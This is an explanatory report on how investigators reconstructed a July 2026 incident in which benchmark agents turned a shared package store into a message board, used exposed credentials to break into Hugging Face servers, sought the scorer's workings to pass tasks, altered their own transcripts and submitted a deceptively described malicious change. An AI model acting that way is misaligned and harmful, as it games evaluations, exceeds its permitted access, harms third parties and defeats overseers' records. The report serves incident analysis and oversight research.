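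The most likely reason is that the questionnaire requires the agent to rate its frustration, while the action plan has no place for it, and a plan for treating a bleeding patient is not where one would normally write about workload. Similarly, a nurse who would rate her frustration at 80 on a form may not mention it in the patient's notes, and that omission would not make the notes dishonest.

The agents' texts contained other signs of difficulty. In the light phase, 2 of 120 assessments and 8 of 120 action plans stated a limit on what the agent could do. In the heavy phase, 62 assessments and 34 plans did. The number of plans that left the core of the task for a person to complete rose from none in the light phase to 88 in the heavy one. A hospital would therefore find most of these difficulties by searching its agents' messages for requests for help, but almost none by searching for words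 like "overwhelmed".

Bai and colleagues treat the scores as reports that the questionnaires elicited, and rightly do not claim that they measure experience. The scores also do not show that the models had more computing to do or that their work got worse. They may not even be about the agent. If a story describes a failing network, a panicking patient and busy staff, a language model can guess, as any reader could, that the worker in it has a heavy workload. One of the six workload questions concerns physical demand, which is hard to interpret for a program that only produced text.

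One test would be to give the models the same stories about a human nurse and ask them to fill in the forms for her. If the scores matched, they would reflect how the models read the story. The agents in this study also only wrote plans and took no real actions, so the trajectories contain nothing like Proton's mailbox to check a report of finished work against.

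## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion in three sets of records

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers at Hugging Face, the site for sharing models and data. Chris could check Ash's report by opening one mailbox, but about 1,200 agents were at work here, and their records are too long for anyone to read in full. Investigators could still check the records against one another because they come from different places.

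The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It reports what two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them, but gave them about $400,000 of free access to its models and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI released its own technical report the same day, 26 August. Hugging Face has published a technical timeline based on its logs.

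### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can break into software through a specified weakness. To prove it has done so, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data stored inside the target. Some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness does not lead to the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

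From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It meant to isolate them from one another, but they shared a store of software packages. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help there, and others found it and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, mostly to look for ways to get a passing score without doing the task as intended. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model has solved.

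On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that people had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

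### What each record contains

| | Agent transcripts | Message-board dump | Hugging Face's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by | OpenAI's evaluation system | The package store, with text that agents chose | Hugging Face's servers |
| Size | About 1,300 transcripts | About 1.2 million entries | About 17,600 recovered actions |
| Act | Each tool call | Each successful post | Each action that reached Hugging Face |
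| Order and time | Order within one transcript, but no times for single actions | A time for each entry | Times on Hugging Face's clocks |
| Actor | The agent whose run it was | The name the agent gave itself | The account or credential used |
| Information the actor had | Nearly everything the model received | What agents could read, but not who read it | Very little |
| Reason | Raw reasoning text | What agents told one another | Nothing |
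| Effect | Whatever the tools returned | The messages that others could find | What changed or left Hugging Face's servers |
| Omissions | Some activity around resets and endings | Messages sent by other routes | Everything that happened elsewhere |

The transcripts include the raw reasoning text, not a summary of it, and many are millions of tokens long.

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The figure of 1.2 million entries is a poor measure of how much the agents communicated, because agents split files across many short entries. Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 ordinary messages and 5,855 files. The files took up 1,048,169 entries, an average of 179 each.

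When the investigators built a second collection of messages from the transcripts, they got about 110,000, compared with about 70,000 messages and files on the board. They think much of the excess consists of messages that agents tried to post but the store rejected, for example because they were too long. A transcript is therefore good evidence that an agent tried to post a message, but only the board can confirm that other agents could read it.

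An agent could post on the board under any name it typed. One agent posted under another's name by accident and set off an action it had not intended. On 13 July, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them, and they signed 429 that day. The names also confused the investigators, who took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects until the transcripts showed that it was an agent, usually the one that handed out much of the work.

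Hugging Face's logs have the opposite problem, because an agent that uses somebody's exposed credentials appears under that person's account, much as the refund agent appeared under the manager's. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI says its staff discovered the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation. These matches between the two companies' records identified OpenAI's agents as the intruders.

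### Two ways of choosing transcripts

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as references to Hugging Face's internet addresses. The search missed most of the agents' activity.

Messages on the board showed that the set of transcripts was incomplete. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and traced only three of those to the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them, which led it to estimate that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI's search terms included the board's address, so it is unclear why the set was so incomplete.

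For the investigators' last visit, in mid-August, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This set and the earlier one together contain about 1,300 different transcripts, so around 180 must be in both.

The rule also determines what the investigation's percentages mean. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board before the attack took part in it, but that does not suggest that the same share of all OpenAI's agents would have. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the board were at most about 6 per cent of them, and most of those 1,200 had probably sought help because their tasks were impossible. The collection has no transcripts from agents that never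 touched the board, including any that gave up on an impossible task.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

The investigators repeated the test with the larger collection, using a new random sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July and again leaving out files. An AI agent searched the transcripts for the point where each message was written.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the tool call that posted the message | 93 |
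| Found the author, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

In three cases the author's transcript broke off before the message appeared, by between half an hour and three and a half hours. Two messages came from a period that a reset had removed from the transcript. In the remaining cases the search found the likely author or a script it had written, but not the moment of posting. (The detailed breakdown that Wijk and colleagues print adds up to 101, so it must contain a slip.)

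They draw two estimates from this test:

$$\text{authors covered} = \frac{93+6}{100} = 99\%, \qquad \text{actions covered} = \frac{93}{100} = 93\%$$

They estimate that "well over 95%" of board activity came from agents in the collection. For "a bit over 90%" of board activity, the collection also contains the action itself. The higher figure is relevant to whether a whole group of agents is missing, and the lower one to whether a particular agent did something that its transcript does not contain.

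With a sample of 100, the usual 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 94.5 to almost 100 per cent for authors and from 86 to 97 per cent for actions, so "well over 95%" is a slightly stronger claim than the sample alone can support. The investigators also calculated that 3 to 4 per cent of the activity was lost through resets, which gives the lower estimate some support.

A reset returned the agent's working environment and memory to an earlier state, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. Both messages from a lost period came from the same agent, which later noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending some messages under its name. Its transcript and memory were missing the same stretch of work, so asking the agent would not have filled the gap.

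Because the test starts from the board, it cannot reveal an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting there, or messages that agents exchanged in some other way. OpenAI estimates that the dump holds at least 95 per cent of the messages that went through the package store, but the investigators did not examine that figure closely. Some agents also passed files to each other through outside services. Someone could run a test in the other direction by drawing 100 of Hugging Face's 17,600 actions at random and looking for each one in the transcripts. Neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI describes such a test.

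### Reconstructing the time of each action

The transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told the investigators it could not recover these with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them.

Agents sometimes learned the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spread the other steps evenly between them. If step $m_1$ happened at time $t_1$ and step $m_2$ at $t_2$, a step $m$ between them gets the time

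$$t(m) = t_1 + \frac{m-m_1}{m_2-m_1}\,(t_2-t_1)$$

Suppose step 100 happened at 14:00 and step 160 at 14:30. Step 120 then gets the time 14:10. But if one command soon after step 100 took 25 minutes and the other steps were quick, step 120 really happened at about 14:27.

Wijk and colleagues measured such errors by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and estimating is easier when another known time is nearby. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten fixed points among them were right to within seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes.

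OpenAI's report ends with a list of timed events, three of which the investigators also date:

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first returns internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 16:07 |

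The agreement between the two accounts is reassuring, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work, and the investigators relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details.

The accounts disagree by seven hours about when the board began. OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01 on 8 July, while the investigators put the first message on the main board at about 23:00. A likely explanation is in the transcript of the agent that started the main board. About seven hours before it asked for help, the agent discovered that it could create entries in the store and made several to see what was possible. OpenAI may have counted one of these as a message. Test entries and messages look much the same in the store's records, and only the transcript shows what the agent was trying to do. The difference could instead come from a smaller board, which was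 in use by 17:00.

Errors of a few minutes hardly matter for the broad course of events, but they matter more for claims about who did something first. The reconstructed times placed one agent's alteration of its transcript before the board existed. The investigators now think the times, the order of the transcript or the label was wrong.

### Entries that agents altered

The agents had altered entries in over 7 per cent of the transcripts, mostly in small tests. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. The investigators found no large or subtle alterations, but concede that a sufficiently good one might leave no trace.

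OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the alterations in the transcripts that OpenAI handed over. The graders and monitors may use a different copy, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Alteration is a remote concern for most of these transcripts, but a single surprising tool result needs confirmation from the board or from Hugging Face.

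The board has a similar weakness. Agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but the investigators saw no attempt succeed. By 19 July, however, agents had administrator control of the system that held the board, and OpenAI made its copy the next day. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed messages in between, partly because the agents had little reason to, but they can't rule it out.

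### From stealing answers to understanding the scorer

In its report, OpenAI describes the models under test as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Hugging Face's side of the events would suggest the same motive, because the agents downloaded private benchmark data from its servers, including one file of 731 megabytes.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer is the program that decides whether an agent has passed.

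The messages on the board make it hard to explain the attack on Hugging Face as a simple theft of answers. Within hours of the first message, and about two days before the attack began, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and one of them had confirmed the method against its own target.

According to the transcripts, the agents carried on because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer made its decisions. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up this check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

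The investigators needed both records. The board's messages are terse and hard to understand without knowing what the author was working on. The investigators used the larger collection of transcripts to see who had written and read each message, and so traced the attack back to the agents' earlier projects on the scorer.

The case is weaker when it comes to numbers. An AI labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, and could give each agent several labels:

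| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, the AI chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other runs for about 30 per cent. These motives are hard to separate because an agent could seek another run's record for either purpose. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail. The labels also depend on reasoning text, which can omit what influenced a choice.

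The agents could already produce the flags, which is better evidence because it does not depend on what they wrote about their motives. This does not apply to every agent, though. Some avoided looking at their own flag because they assumed that looking would count against them in the scoring, so a genuine solution would still have been useful to them. The attack probably served both purposes, with the scorer more important for most agents.

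OpenAI's report is partly consistent with this. It mentions that models tried to convince the grader they had not cheated, but does not connect this with the attack on Hugging Face. The two reports came out on the same day, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

### What the companies' accounts leave open

Hugging Face's timeline and the transcripts match on how the attack ended. Hugging Face reports that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and in transcripts from that day agents find that their credentials no longer work. One agent took an error message to mean that a service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. The transcript accurately records the error and the agent's explanation, but the explanation was probably wrong.

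The accounts are harder to compare on the size of the attack because they count different things. OpenAI lists 41 Hugging Face machines on which agents ran commands and four private code repositories that the agents downloaded. Hugging Face counts 17,600 actions, and one download could involve a single action or hundreds.

Nobody has explained why so many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. All 11 agents that an AI had identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by then. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down, because the agents had not been discussing a common deadline. The investigators did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this, and OpenAI's list of events has no entry for the stoppage. The cause matters because someone reading only Hugging Face's logs might attribute the drop in activity to a loss of interest or a successful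 defence.

The records from before 7 July are also sparse. OpenAI told the investigators that it had switched to a new package store on 6 July and that this erased the earlier messages. In its own report, OpenAI wrote that staff had preserved the old system's storage, and it dated a message there to 12 May. The earlier messages may therefore still exist, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch. OpenAI had set the dates of their inquiry, 26 June to 13 July.

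### An investigation that relied on AI readers

If the average transcript has three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need around a century of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. Wijk and colleagues had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it by hand. Their knowledge of the transcripts is therefore largely work-as-analysed.

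They caught several errors. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception found none of the altered entries.

Bias in how the AI describes events is harder to correct than an error of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used a harmless-sounding description to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

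GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not notice any deception in its analysis, but they say they might have missed it. A different company's model would have been more independent, though it could also have had blind spots.

How much this matters depends on the finding. An exact search for the board's address needs no judgement, and a person can check whether a message matches the tool call that posted it. The count of agents that considered alerting a human is much less reliable. The AI's search returned ten candidates, of which only three to six were real, and nobody knows how many cases it missed. None of the agents in the real cases went on to alert a human.

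People outside OpenAI can check even less. The investigators' private report to the company contained over 100 pieces of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.
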